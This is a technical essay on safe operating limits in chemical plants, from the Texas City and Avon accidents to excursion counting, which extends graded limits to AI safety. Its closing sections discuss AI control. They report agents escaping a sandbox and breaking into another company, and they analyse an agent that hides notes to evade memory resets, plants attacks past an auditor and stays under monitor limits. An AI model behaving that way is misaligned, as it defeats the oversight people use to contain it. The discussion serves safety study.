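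They could have found the error with simple arithmetic. The feed was 20,000 barrels a day, or 35,000 gallons an hour, and each foot of the tower held about 910 gallons. With nothing flowing out, the level would rise 38 feet an hour. Starting from 13 feet at 9:51, it would reach 67 feet by 11:16, the same level CSB later calculated. Even with the false outflow of 4,100 barrels a day, the calculated rise would have been 30 feet an hour. But the procedure did not include this calculation, and the control screen did not clearly show the imbalance between the flows.

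Just after 12:40 p.m. the operators became concerned about the lack of flow out of the tower and began to open the drain valve. Liquid started to leave the tower at 12:59. Opening the valve was the right correction, but it sped up the overflow because the hot liquid passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed. The contents of the tower expanded further, and at 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top into a pipe that led down to three relief valves.

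The valves opened and sent about 52,000 gallons towards a drum and its open stack, which had a combined capacity of less than 23,000 gallons. Some of the liquid drained into a sewer, and some shot out of the top of the stack. Meanwhile, the board operator noticed that the drum's high-level alarm had not sounded and kept trying to reduce the pressure. The vapour ignited at 1:20, most likely from an idling diesel pickup truck. All 15 people who died were contractors in or near temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum.

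### Nineteen startups

The crew had not done anything unusual. CSB examined computer records of 19 startups of this tower, including the last one, over five years. In 15 of them the liquid rose beyond the transmitter's range, in eight of those for more than an hour. The pressure passed its alarm setting in 14. Level and pressure both stayed within their limits in only one startup. BP did not investigate any of the 18 startups before the last one.

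The operators had a reason to overfill the tower. The level swung widely during startup, and if the tower ran empty, the furnace that heated its contents could lose flow and be damaged. A low-flow trip protected the furnace, but it would have interrupted the startup. Overfilling the tower had no such immediate consequence, and no trip guarded against it. Over the 19 startups, the tower spent more than 50 hours above its high-level alarm and about five below its low-level alarm.

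After the accident, BP emphasised that following the procedure would have prevented it. That is probably true, since the procedure would have kept the drain valve under automatic control. But the procedure gave operators no way to handle the swings in level, even though managers certified it as accurate every year. Operators had to choose between following it and using a method that had worked 18 times.

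### Institute, and equipment on standby

On 28 August 2008, a vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two people. The plant was restarting a unit after replacing the vessel and upgrading the control system. CSB found that, despite these major changes, Bayer had not applied its standard pre-startup review to the new control system, had not tested and calibrated the equipment, and had given operators too little training on the new controls. Operators had also bypassed interlocks that kept pesticide waste out of the vessel until the vessel contained hot solvent. The waste built up instead of breaking down gradually, and the reaction ran away. In its digest, CSB warns against bypassing critical safety devices while troubleshooting a startup.

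Equipment on standby can seem safer than it is. At a chemical plant in Pascagoula, Mississippi, a distillation column had been idle for five weeks in 2002 with 1,200 gallons of a reactive chemical still inside. Steam leaked through closed valves and heated the chemical until the column exploded. The CSB recommends that companies keep monitoring temperature and pressure in idle equipment and specify the conditions under which staff must empty it.

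Putting equipment on standby may also remove a layer of protection. At the Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana, a spare heat exchanger had been shut off for 16 months, and propane had leaked into it. The valves that isolated it also cut it off from its relief valve. In June 2013, about three minutes after hot water began to flow through the exchanger, the expanding propane burst it, killing two workers. According to Clarke, Williams had no written procedure for switching the exchangers.

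In February 2015, an explosion damaged ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, while its catalytic cracking unit was on standby. Hydrocarbons had leaked backwards through the idle unit into a dust collector whose electrical supply was still on. The refinery had no safe operating limits for this standby state and had not decided which conditions would require a full shutdown.

### Limits for each state, and places to stop

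The remedy is to give each operating state its own limits and to set conditions for moving from one state to the next. The table below lists these limits and conditions for the batch reactor, again with invented details.

| State | Limits in force | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | None on temperature | Trip and alarms tested, injection tank full |
| Heating | Maximum rate of rise; high alarm at 120 °C; trip at 131 °C | Hold at 90 °C: turn off the steam, open the cooling valve and confirm that the temperature falls |
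| Reaction | Alarms at 100 and 120 °C; trip at 131 °C | Laboratory sample shows that the reaction has finished |
| Cooling | High alarm at 120 °C; trip at 131 °C | Batch below 40 °C |
| Standby after a trip | Alarm on any temperature rise; maximum time before emptying | Vessel empty and restart authorised |

The low-temperature alarm applies only during the reaction, but the trip stays active whenever there is a batch in the vessel.

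The stop at 90 °C is a hold point, where nobody may continue until a test has succeeded. On the earlier figures, the batch gives off a quarter as much heat at 90 °C as at 110 °C, and full cooling can remove nine times the heat given off at 90 °C. If a clogged strainer has cut the cooling capacity by three quarters, the operator will see a weak response to cooling at 90 °C and can still bring the temperature down. At 110 °C the same blockage would lead to a runaway.

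A fifteen-minute hold in an eight-hour batch cuts the plant's output by about 3%, and managers who are behind schedule will be tempted to skip it. Some processes also cannot wait safely at an intermediate stage, because the ingredients keep reacting or the steel is still cold enough to be brittle. The overnight pause at Texas City shows that an interruption needs its own instructions and a clear record for the next crew.

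State-dependent limits also create more values to calculate, test and keep up to date. A plant with 300 limits and five states could have up to 1,500. If the control system registers the wrong state, it applies the wrong limits, as with the suppressed alarms described earlier.

Finding these limits takes a procedural HAZOP. The Chemical Processing article describes ExxonMobil's version, which has 20 guide words of its own, such as "who", "when" and "how long". In 2008 the company analysed about 1,200 findings from 27 such studies, or roughly 44 per study. By the time of the article, more than 90% of its manufacturing sites had completed a first round. Torrance had its explosion five years later. The accident shows that a company can have a good method and still miss a state, but not that the method fails, because Torrance may have been one of the remaining sites or its study may not have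 covered the standby state.

More staff and training would also help. CSB recommends that experienced, technically trained staff support every startup and that operators have simulators to practise on. Clarke also recommends annual tests on startup and restart procedures, and a culture that does not penalise operators for shutting down when they are unsure what is happening. At Texas City, BP had cut its central training staff from 28 to 8, and the one board operator was running three units.

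A start permissive might have been the cheapest safeguard there. If the control system had refused to resume the feed or light the furnace while the high-level alarm was active, the day shift could not have continued the startup. It would also have blocked many of the earlier startups, and BP would have had to fix the level swings to run the unit reliably.

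## How limits erode and what counting excursions shows

Before the Texas City explosion, operators had started up the same tower 18 times without an explosion, although they had overfilled it in most of those startups. That record is weak evidence of safety, because even if one such startup in twenty ended in disaster, a refinery would have about a 40% chance of getting through 18 in a row. But people tend to take each harmless excursion as a sign that the limit is too strict. Safety specialists call this normalised deviation, and it can shrink a safety margin without anyone deciding to do so.

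### How a margin disappears

In January 1997 an explosion at Tosco's Avon refinery in California killed one person and injured 46. It happened in a hydrocracker, a unit that uses hydrogen to break heavy oil into lighter products. EPA (1998) found that operators had not followed the emergency procedure, which required them to depressurize the reactor and shut it down, and that management had tolerated risky practices.

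According to a summary of the investigation reports by The Militant, a socialist newspaper, the procedure applied once the reactor reached 800 °F (427 °C). The operators apparently thought their instruments were wrong and made the adjustments that had worked before. Staff had reported at least four similar events in the previous six months.

Those successes probably depended on catching the temperature early. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, warns that a hydrocracker can heat up by 50 °C or more a minute in a runaway, too fast for operators to respond reliably. It recommends equipment that releases the pressure automatically.

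A limit is easier to ignore when operators doubt their instruments. The Loss Prevention Bulletin (2023) describes an earlier hydrocracker accident in which a hot spot exceeded the vessel's design temperature 17 days before the runaway. Corrosion had ruined most of the temperature indicators, so the operators assumed the one showing the hot spot had failed too.

A margin can also shrink through changes that each look reasonable. Suppose the batch reactor's alarm at 120 °C sounds too often, and an engineer moves it to 125 °C. Later the company makes each batch a third larger, as T2 did, with the same cooling jacket. The control system opens the cooling valve further, so the batches still run at 110 °C. But the temperature above which full cooling no longer works falls from about 129 °C to about 124 °C.

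| | Alarm at 120 °C | Alarm at 125 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Original batch | 9 °C of margin | 4 °C of margin |
| Larger batch | 4 °C of margin | Alarm sounds 1 °C too late |

The alarm still sounds in time for extra cooling water to help if only one of the changes is made, but not if both are. Moving the alarm also leaves only 10 minutes between the alarm and the trip if all cooling has stopped, which is too little time to switch strainers.

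When the engineer moves the alarm, the written procedures may keep the old value, and so may the software that plans the week's production. Chemical Processing's *Heed the Warning* (2012), by a product manager at the control system supplier Honeywell, describes sites whose control applications hold conflicting limits for the same measurement. Planners who cannot check their targets against all the limits may push equipment too hard. The article recommends a single store of limits, which could also detect an alarm set beyond its trip. A single store would prevent conflicting copies, but an error in it would reach every system, and there would be no second copy to check it against.

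### Management of change and how it fails

The main defence against this kind of erosion is management of change, a formal review before anyone alters the process. OSHA's rule requires one for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, but not for replacing a part with one that meets the same specification. The company has to consider the technical basis for the change, its effects on safety and health, any revisions to the procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorise it.

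A reviewer of the reactor's alarm would ask why 120 °C was wrong and whether an operator can respond in 10 minutes. A less careful reviewer might check only that the alarm still sounds while full cooling can work. That reviewer would approve the new alarm setting for the original batch, and also the larger batch if the file still listed the alarm at 120 °C. A review therefore has to start from the plant's current limits and include earlier changes that reduced the same margin.

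Some changes never get a review because nobody thinks of them as changes. CSB's *Management of Change*, a 2001 safety bulletin, argues that companies should apply the method to operational deviations as well as planned changes. One of its two cases is a fire that killed six people in November 1998 at Equilon's refinery in Anacortes, Washington. About 37 hours earlier, the refinery had lost electric power and steam while it was filling a drum in the unit that turns heavy oil into coke. Tarry oil in the pipes began to solidify. When the steam came back, operators could not inject it into the drum by the normal route, so the usual procedure no longer fitted the situation, even though nobody had proposed a change to the process.

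For such cases, CSB advises companies to define safe limits and train staff to recognise when a departure is large enough to need a review. It also advises them to involve people from several disciplines, match the level of approval to the hazard, and communicate new procedures and their safe limits in writing. But if the limits have already drifted, staff who rely on them to decide when to start a review will start it too late.

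The effects of a change may also take a long time to appear. A new crude oil might corrode a pipe for years before causing a leak, by which time the people who approved the change may have left. AIChE's *Effects from Changes May Take Years to Appear* (2023) warns of this delay and advises staff to watch for changes such as new flow routes.

At the Avon refinery, recommendations from several earlier incidents never made it into the procedures, according to the Clean Hydrogen Partnership's accident database.

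### Counting excursions

If margins erode gradually, a company might notice by counting how often the process crosses its limits. API's *Recommended Practice 754* (2021), the refining industry's guide to safety indicators, sorts events into four tiers. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) uses the same tiers.

| Tier | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
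| 1 | Releases with serious consequences | A fire that costs the company at least $100,000 |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A fire that costs $2,500 to $100,000 |
| 3 | Challenges to the protective layers | An excursion beyond a safe operating limit |
| 4 | Weaknesses in discipline and management | Problems that an audit finds |

The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP) publishes a similar guide, Report 456, for oil and gas production. According to Malaspina (2024), in *The new IOGP 456 3rd Ed*, the third edition appeared in May 2023 and follows API's framework.

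Tiers 1 and 2 have common thresholds, so companies can compare their rates per hour worked. API lets each company or facility define its own Tier 3 measures, which CCPS considers too specific to a site for benchmarking. CCPS's examples of near misses include both excursions that leave the normal operating limits but stay within the safety limits and excursions that require an emergency shutdown. A site that counts both kinds will report far more than one that counts only the second. Companies also calculate the limits differently, as the exida survey showed, which leads Stauffer to ask how anyone can compare sites.

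Raw counts can also be too large to use. The Honeywell author reports that counting every alarm breach often produced hundreds or thousands of excursions a month, mostly brief ones that the operator or control system was already correcting. A company can leave excursions shorter than a minimum time out of the count. Like an alarm delay, that minimum has to suit the variable.

A rising count may even be a good sign. CCPS says that near-miss reports often increase when a company starts a reporting programme, because staff have become more aware of near misses.

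### What Celanese reported

*Know Your Limits* (Forest, 2018) describes how the chemical company Celanese rebuilt its safe operating limits in a programme of the same name, a name it took from Flint Hills Resources. Staff reviewed every limit, documented its technical basis, and added it to the procedures and operators' certification. They also linked the limits to alarm reviews and reported excursions as incidents. Forest, who was Celanese's senior director of process safety, says the programme contributed to a fall in releases. He argues that well-chosen limits give warning before a trip or relief valve has to act.

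It is hard to tell how much of the fall came from the limits. Celanese also ran "Walk the Line", which trains workers to check that pipes and valves lead where they should before using them. Costa, in *Walk the line initiative*, says that Celanese introduced it worldwide in 2013 after high numbers of such releases in 2010 and 2011. In *US Celanese shares process-safety programme with trade groups* (2019), Forest told ICIS that wrong line-ups cause 30% of all accidents. If that is even roughly right, Walk the Line could account for much of the improvement. Training operators on their limits and making them report excursions may also have helped, whether or not the counts predicted anything.

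### Estimating the chance of a trip

Counting excursions gives each one the same weight. It is more informative to record how far each excursion got and which response stopped it. In *Dynamic risk analysis using alarm databases to improve process safety*, Pariyani, Seider and colleagues (2012) did this with alarm records from a refinery's catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into petrol and other products. Each event starts when a variable leaves its normal range and ends when a response brings it back or the unit shuts down. They condensed the paths of about a million such events, from several months of operation, into a compact record.

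They then estimated how often each response fails, using Bayesian statistics, which combine prior opinion with the observed successes and failures. The responses are not independent, since a crew that handles one alarm badly may handle the next one badly too. The method therefore links their failure rates and uses data on one response to help estimate another.

Oktem, Seider and colleagues (2013) published figures for one important variable over 13 equal periods. The table multiplies their averages together. The last failure rate is not in their article but follows from their estimates of trips and accidents.

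| Response | Chance that it fails | Events per period still unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control system | | 142 |
| Operator, after the first alarm | 7.4% | 10.5 |
| Operator, after the second alarm | 85.1% | 8.9 |
| Automatic override controller | 1.7% | 0.15 |
| Emergency shutdown | About 20% | 0.03 |

The study estimates one emergency shutdown in about eight periods and one accident in about 31, although no accident occurred while it ran. The refinery can learn most from the second operator response, which failed six times out of seven. The estimate is based on more than 100 events during the study. The disturbances that reach this stage may be the fast ones that no operator could stop, or the two alarms may be too close together. The refinery can investigate both possibilities, and meanwhile it should try to stop events before the second alarm.

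The accident estimate is much weaker. On these averages, events should have reached the emergency shutdown system only about twice in the whole study. With no prior opinion, a standard formula gives a one in four chance of failure after two successes, so the 20% figure probably reflects the lack of data and the prior opinion used more than the quality of the equipment.

The periods were probably weeks, since Oktem and colleagues describe weekly updates. An accident every 31 weeks would be alarming. If the shutdown system failed once in 100 demands instead, the estimate would fall to about one accident in 13 years. Oktem and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty is large and that more data would reduce it.

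Even so, they conclude that the unit meets the second of the standard reliability levels for trips, at which a trip fails less than once in 100 demands. They base this on the chance, about one in 1,000, that an abnormal event gets past all the earlier responses, but that figure measures how often the plant needs the trip rather than how often the trip fails. A trip that failed one time in five would not meet even the lowest level. Two of the four researchers founded a company that sells software for this kind of analysis.

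In *Risk Analysis using Large Alarm Databases*, Fan, Seider and colleagues applied the method to three years of data from an Air Liquide unit that makes hydrogen from natural gas. They found 70,240 events in the mildest category, 296 in the middle category and 5,113 in the most critical category. About 7% of events went beyond the mildest category, almost the same share as at the refinery, and about 95% of those became most critical. A manager who watched only the middle category would have missed nearly all the serious events.

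Trip predictions are easier to test than accident predictions because trips happen often enough. In *Data driven Bayesian network to predict critical alarm*, Mietkiewicz and Madsen report reliably predicting trips from the alarm log of an offshore gas plant. Such a model could warn operators in time to avoid a shutdown. But a trip that works is a success for the safety system, so predicting one does not show that the model could predict an explosion.

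### Whether small excursions predict large accidents

AIChE's *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators* (2016) claims that a good programme of indicators "will serve as your crystal ball". This is plausible when small and large events share a cause. The overfilled tower at Texas City and the hot reactor at Avon had each crossed the same limits before its accident, so counting those excursions would have shown where to look.

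Many accidents develop without a recorded excursion. Nearly half of the large losses in Jarvis and Goddard's sample came from equipment failures, most of them caused by corrosion, which may not change any control-room reading. A wrong valve line-up can send liquid into the wrong tank while every reading upstream looks normal. At Buncefield, the stuck gauge would have recorded no excursion during the filling that led to the explosion. The gauge had often stuck before, and those events could have been counted, but they were instrument failures rather than excursions.

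Suppose a site has 100 excursions a year and one in 10,000 leads to a major accident, so excursions cause an average of one major accident every 100 years. Suppose corrosion causes them at the same rate. If the site halves its excursions and nothing else changes, its total risk falls by only a quarter. If managers took money from inspections to achieve this, the total risk could rise even while the excursion count fell.

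No single site could check the prediction against its own accidents, because it might go a century without one. Researchers would need to compare many sites, but excursions have no common definition, and the API survey collects only Tier 1 and Tier 2 events (API, 2022). If companies shared their excursion counts and limits, researchers could at least test whether excursions predict those smaller releases.

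### Improving the count without improving the plant

A site can also reduce its excursion count by moving its limits. Suppose the batch reactor's peak temperature averages 113 °C, with a standard deviation of 5 °C, over 200 batches a year. About 16 batches a year exceed 120 °C, and fewer than two exceed 125 °C. Raising the operating limit from 120 to 125 °C would cut the count by 90%, but the reactor would run as before and the operator would have less time to respond.

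This can happen without dishonesty. The 2021 guides from API and CCPS moved releases of strong acids and bases to a lower category, partly because they tended to do less harm than toxic or flammable releases. CCPS notes that this may reduce the number of reported events without reducing the amounts released. A programme that reviews every limit, as Celanese's did, can also raise or lower the count just by correcting the limits.

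A company can guard against this by counting excursions against both the old and the new limit for a year after each change. It can also record the peak value and duration of each excursion, so that engineers can recalculate the count for any limit. The most useful figure may be the smallest distance between the process and its safe limit, if the safe limit is based on the equipment and the chemistry. If the company later raises that limit, it should recalculate the earlier distances, or the record will falsely show that the margin grew.

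## Writing AI safety properties as graded limits

Engineers can record how close a batch came to its safe limit because they know which variable matters and roughly how fast it can rise. To keep the same record for an AI system, a developer must first define which states are safe, how the system can move from one state to another, and how quickly. Guaranteed-safe AI, a 2024 research proposal, requires much of this in mathematical form. It does not specify margins, but one can add margins like those used in plants.

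### Guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that AI systems in safety-critical uses should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They think testing alone cannot show this, because testers may miss a serious failure. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before releasing it, and users got around its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want developers to give each system a quantitative guarantee, which has three parts:

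- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. For each state and action, it gives the possible next states and their probabilities, or a set of possible probabilities where nobody knows the exact ones.
- A safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a world model and a policy, which is the rule the AI uses to choose its actions. The number could be the probability of avoiding harm.
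- A verifier calculates or estimates that number. The system passes if the result falls in a permitted range.

Suppose an AI system operates the cooling valve on the batch reactor. The world model would predict the temperature for any valve position. The specification might require a 99.9% chance that no batch exceeds 150 °C in a year, and the verifier would try to prove that the AI's way of operating the valve meets this requirement.

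The proof applies to the modelled reactor, and the real one may differ. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds for the real reactor with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 1 in 1,000, that lower bound is 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. As one remedy, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting the system run for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A plant's checks before a restart are similar.

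The largest attempt to develop the idea is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple designed it to show that AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees. He also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. In November 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a team to train specialised models, because it expected general-purpose models to gain the necessary skills anyway, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). ARIA also cancelled a second round of projects in which AI would control physical systems, according to its *Safeguarded AI* web page.

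The programme now concentrates on formal verification tools, with cybersecurity as their first application. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The work most similar to running a chemical plant has therefore lost some of its expected funding, although development of the mathematics continues.

Other researchers have taken up parts of the idea. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn world models that can measure and correct departures from a specification. Such measurements would be useful for graded limits, which depend on the size of a departure.

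### A graded safety property

Dalrymple and colleagues give an example that is already partly graded, a self-driving car that has to satisfy a full set of rules in the conditions its designers planned for and a smaller core set in all other conditions. Monitors check whether the planned conditions still hold and switch to a backup system if they don't. There may be several levels of backup. Switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the backup has to bring the car to a safe state.

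The example does not specify how much room or time the car needs between levels. The definition below adds this. It is new, modelled on the limits in a process plant, and was not proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues. It uses three sets of states, each inside the next.

| Set of states | In the batch reactor | Required response on leaving the set |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 to 120 °C | An alarm sounds, and the controller or an operator brings the temperature back |
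| Operating | Up to 131 °C | A trip stops the reaction, and the reactor stays off until a person authorises a restart |
| Safe | Up to 150 °C | People leave the building, and emergency services respond |

The operating set is wider than the normal operating range because it includes a warning zone from 120 to 131 °C, where the batch may stay briefly while someone corrects the problem.

The property also needs a timing condition. For every state in which the process can leave the operating set:

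shortest time to leave the safe set > detection time + action time

The left side comes from the world model, assuming that nobody responds. Detection time is the longest delay before the trip registers the crossing. Action time is the longest further delay before the trip can keep the process inside the safe set.

Because of instrument error, a trip set at 131 °C may not act until the batch is at 135 °C. From there, an uncooled batch reaches 150 °C in about nine minutes. The thermometer may lag by 40 seconds, and the chemical that stops the reaction takes five minutes to work, so the condition holds with more than three minutes to spare.

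The condition has to cover mistakes by the AI as well as equipment failures. Suppose the AI also controls the heating steam and wrongly turns it on, which heats the batch by a further 2 °C a minute. The batch then goes from 135 to 150 °C in about four minutes, and the chemical takes effect too late. The engineers could make the trip close the steam valve as well, or set the trip lower.

A similar condition has to hold between the alarm and the trip, but only for disturbances slow enough for an operator to correct, as in a plant.

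### Counting what is common and bounding what is rare

Requiring a condition to hold on every path is often too strict, because a realistic world model will include some very unlikely path to disaster. A probabilistic version, also a new construction, instead sets a maximum rate for leaving each set. The table gives invented maximum rates for one reactor and the evidence that would support each with 95% confidence, assuming the events are independent and occur at a steady rate.

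| Event | Maximum rate | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Batch leaves the normal set | 25 a year | One year with 16 such batches |
| Batch leaves the operating set | Once in 10 years | 30 years without a trip |
| Batch leaves the safe set | Once in 1,000 years | 3,000 years without an accident |

No company can wait 3,000 years, but it can estimate the last rate from the others:

rate of leaving the safe set ≤ rate of leaving the operating set × chance that the trip fails + rate of jumps

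Thirty reactor-years without a trip support a rate of at most once in 10 years for leaving the operating set, and 300 successful tests of the trip support a failure chance of at most 1 in 100. If there are no jumps, meaning moves out of the safe set too sudden for the trip to catch, multiplying the two gives a rate of at most once in 1,000 years for leaving the safe set. Ten similar reactors could supply the operating record in three years.

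But if jumps happen once in 100 years, the total is about once in 90 years, and neither the excursion count nor the trip tests would reveal this. For an AI system, jumps could easily be the largest term, because a model may go from behaving normally to doing something harmful in one step.

Some regulators set two limits on the same risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the British nuclear industry, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. This is a precedent for graded limits on probability, but both limits concern deaths, so neither covers a more frequent event that could be counted.

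ARIA's tools may eventually be able to express such properties. Ammann describes specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. The programme also plans to support barrier functions, which can prove that a system starting in one set of states never reaches another.

### An AI that operates a plant

A company that uses an AI system to control a reactor already has the variables, the limits and much of the world model. The AI replaces the ordinary control system, but the alarm, trip and relief device stay in place. They protect the plant only if they remain independent of the AI, so the AI should not be able to change setpoints, shelve alarms or bypass a trip.

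Independent limits still leave the AI free to use up the margin. Suppose the AI controls the batch reactor's temperature more steadily, cutting the standard deviation of the peaks from 5 to 1 °C, and raises the average peak from 113 to 118 °C to finish batches sooner. About five batches a year now exceed 120 °C, down from 16. But if the cooling stops at the average peak, the batch reaches the trip limit in 28 minutes instead of 47, so operators have 40% less time to respond. A graded property should therefore also limit how long the process spends near the edge of its normal range.

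### When the hazard is the model's own conduct

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists four conditions for controlling a system, drawn from system safety engineering. The controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves. The reactor's trip meets all four. The developer of an AI agent that writes software or browses the web can set goals for the agent and stop it, but has no instrument that measures how close the agent is to causing harm, and can only roughly predict what it will do next.

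Hazard analysis can suggest what to measure. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that the leading AI companies mention workshops and expert discussions in their safety frameworks but describe no systematic method for finding hazards. He tried systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson, the HAZOP critic cited earlier, helped develop. He analyzed an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, has access to secret code, and might try to leak it. A weaker AI model and a human auditor check the agent's work, and software resets the agent's memory between tasks.

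The analysis starts with losses that the company wants to avoid, such as the theft of its code, and the hazards that could lead to them. It then maps who controls what. For each command, such as an order to shut the agent down, the analyst asks four questions:

- Could it be dangerous not to give the command?
- Could it be dangerous to give it?
- Could it come too early, too late or in the wrong order?
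- Could it last too long or stop too soon?

These questions work like the guide words in a HAZOP, but they apply to commands instead of flows and temperatures. The analyst then works out how each dangerous command could arise. The first column below lists four of Mylius's results. The other two columns are illustrative additions showing how each result might lead to a limit.

| Dangerous command or action | Variable to measure | Response when it crosses a limit |
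|---|---|---|
| Staff delay the shutdown after an attempted theft | Time from alert to shutdown in drills | Make the shutdown automatic |
| The memory reset does not work | Amount the agent remembers in tests after a reset | Stop new tasks and repair the reset |
| The auditor approves malicious code | Share of planted attacks that the auditor misses | Add a second auditor |
| The agent hides notes in files to get around the reset | Number of small changes to files unrelated to its task | Block further changes and inspect the files |

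The first three variables measure how well the safeguards work, as tests of a trip do. Only the last measures what the agent is doing, and unlike a reactor, a capable agent that knew the limit could deliberately stay below it.

Mylius's demonstration covers one of the 18 hazards in his list, and he does not claim that only STPA could find these problems. Like a HAZOP, STPA identifies variables but not the values at which to set limits. The analysis did uncover an organisational cause that a purely technical review might miss. In the delayed-shutdown scenario, staff detect the attempted theft but let the agent finish because managers want the research done.

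Whether the AI is still contained does show how near it is to causing harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI afterwards replayed the recorded activity through a new monitoring system, which raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A new control can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of a command, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. On these figures, detecting the escape and stopping the agents would have taken a small part of the time before the break-in, even if staff had needed several hours to decide.

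This was a favourable test, since OpenAI already knew about the incident when it built the new system. The timing condition also depends on the fastest path to harm, which may take much less time than the one in July. In September a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. If the model had needed only ten minutes to do damage, both the alert and the review would have come too late.

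Monitors also have something like instrument error. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes tests of how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. If a monitor becomes less reliable, an earlier alarm may not help, because the monitor may not detect that the model has crossed the limit.

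### What capability thresholds measure

AI developers set limits mostly on what a model is able to do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes two levels. A High model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical model could create unprecedented new ones. Under the framework, OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

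OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first model to receive that rating. In August it could not rule out that a later model, Astra, was Critical, and it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September.

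Other developers use similar limits. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds on its tests, which a model should reach before it reaches a critical capability level. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known kinds and CB-2 for novel ones. Of these, an alert threshold is the most like a plant's alarm, because it leaves a margin before the critical level. That margin has to cover the progress a model could make before the next test.

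Still, capability thresholds are more like the quantity of chemicals that brings a plant under OSHA's rule than like a temperature limit. A plant with 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid can do more damage than one with 1,000, so it must take more precautions, but operators can't tell from the quantity whether a fire is about to start. Likewise, evaluators can't tell from a model's ability to write an attack whether it is attacking anyone today.

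A model that crosses the High capability threshold also usually keeps its abilities and gets more safeguards, whereas a trip brings an overheated batch back to a safe temperature. Each model crosses a threshold at most once, so these crossings cannot provide the frequent warnings that the probabilistic version needs.

The thresholds are still useful because stronger models need stronger protection. Koessler and colleagues consider a model's capabilities a better proxy for risk than the computing power used to train it, and easier to evaluate than risk itself. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. Engineers also start from the harm when they set a trip.

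A threshold also needs a clear response. In February 2026, safety experts said OpenAI had not applied the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that these safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown. Hydrogen attack on steel also depends on two variables, but refiners have a published curve that combines them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so its definitions may change.

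OpenAI has since added something closer to a plant's operating states. According to its November account, models pass through research, use by employees and public release, and need a safety review before each move. During research, OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring because it is less certain that a model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend. As the model gets wider access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and controls in the surrounding system.

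### Objections and replies

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) raises the most detailed objections. It predates today's AI agents, but most of its points do not depend on how capable the models are.

Khlaaf objects to applying failure rates from hardware to AI. Engineers can measure how fast a pump wears out, but software fails because of design flaws, and the same flaw can cause a failure whenever the same conditions occur. The graded property partly avoids this problem because the failure rate it requires is that of the trip, which can be a simple device such as a switch that cuts off network access. The rate at which a model leaves its operating set is harder to defend. It reflects how often ordinary users trigger a flaw, but an attacker who discovers the flaw can trigger it every time. Rates measured in ordinary use therefore should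 not count as evidence about deliberate misuse.

She also argues that it is hard to say how much risk is tolerable from failures that nobody can yet quantify. Koessler and colleagues agree that risk estimates for AI are highly unreliable, and they think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide what risk is acceptable. A developer can set the inner limits by observing what the system normally does, but setting the outer limit requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, as it does in aviation and nuclear power.

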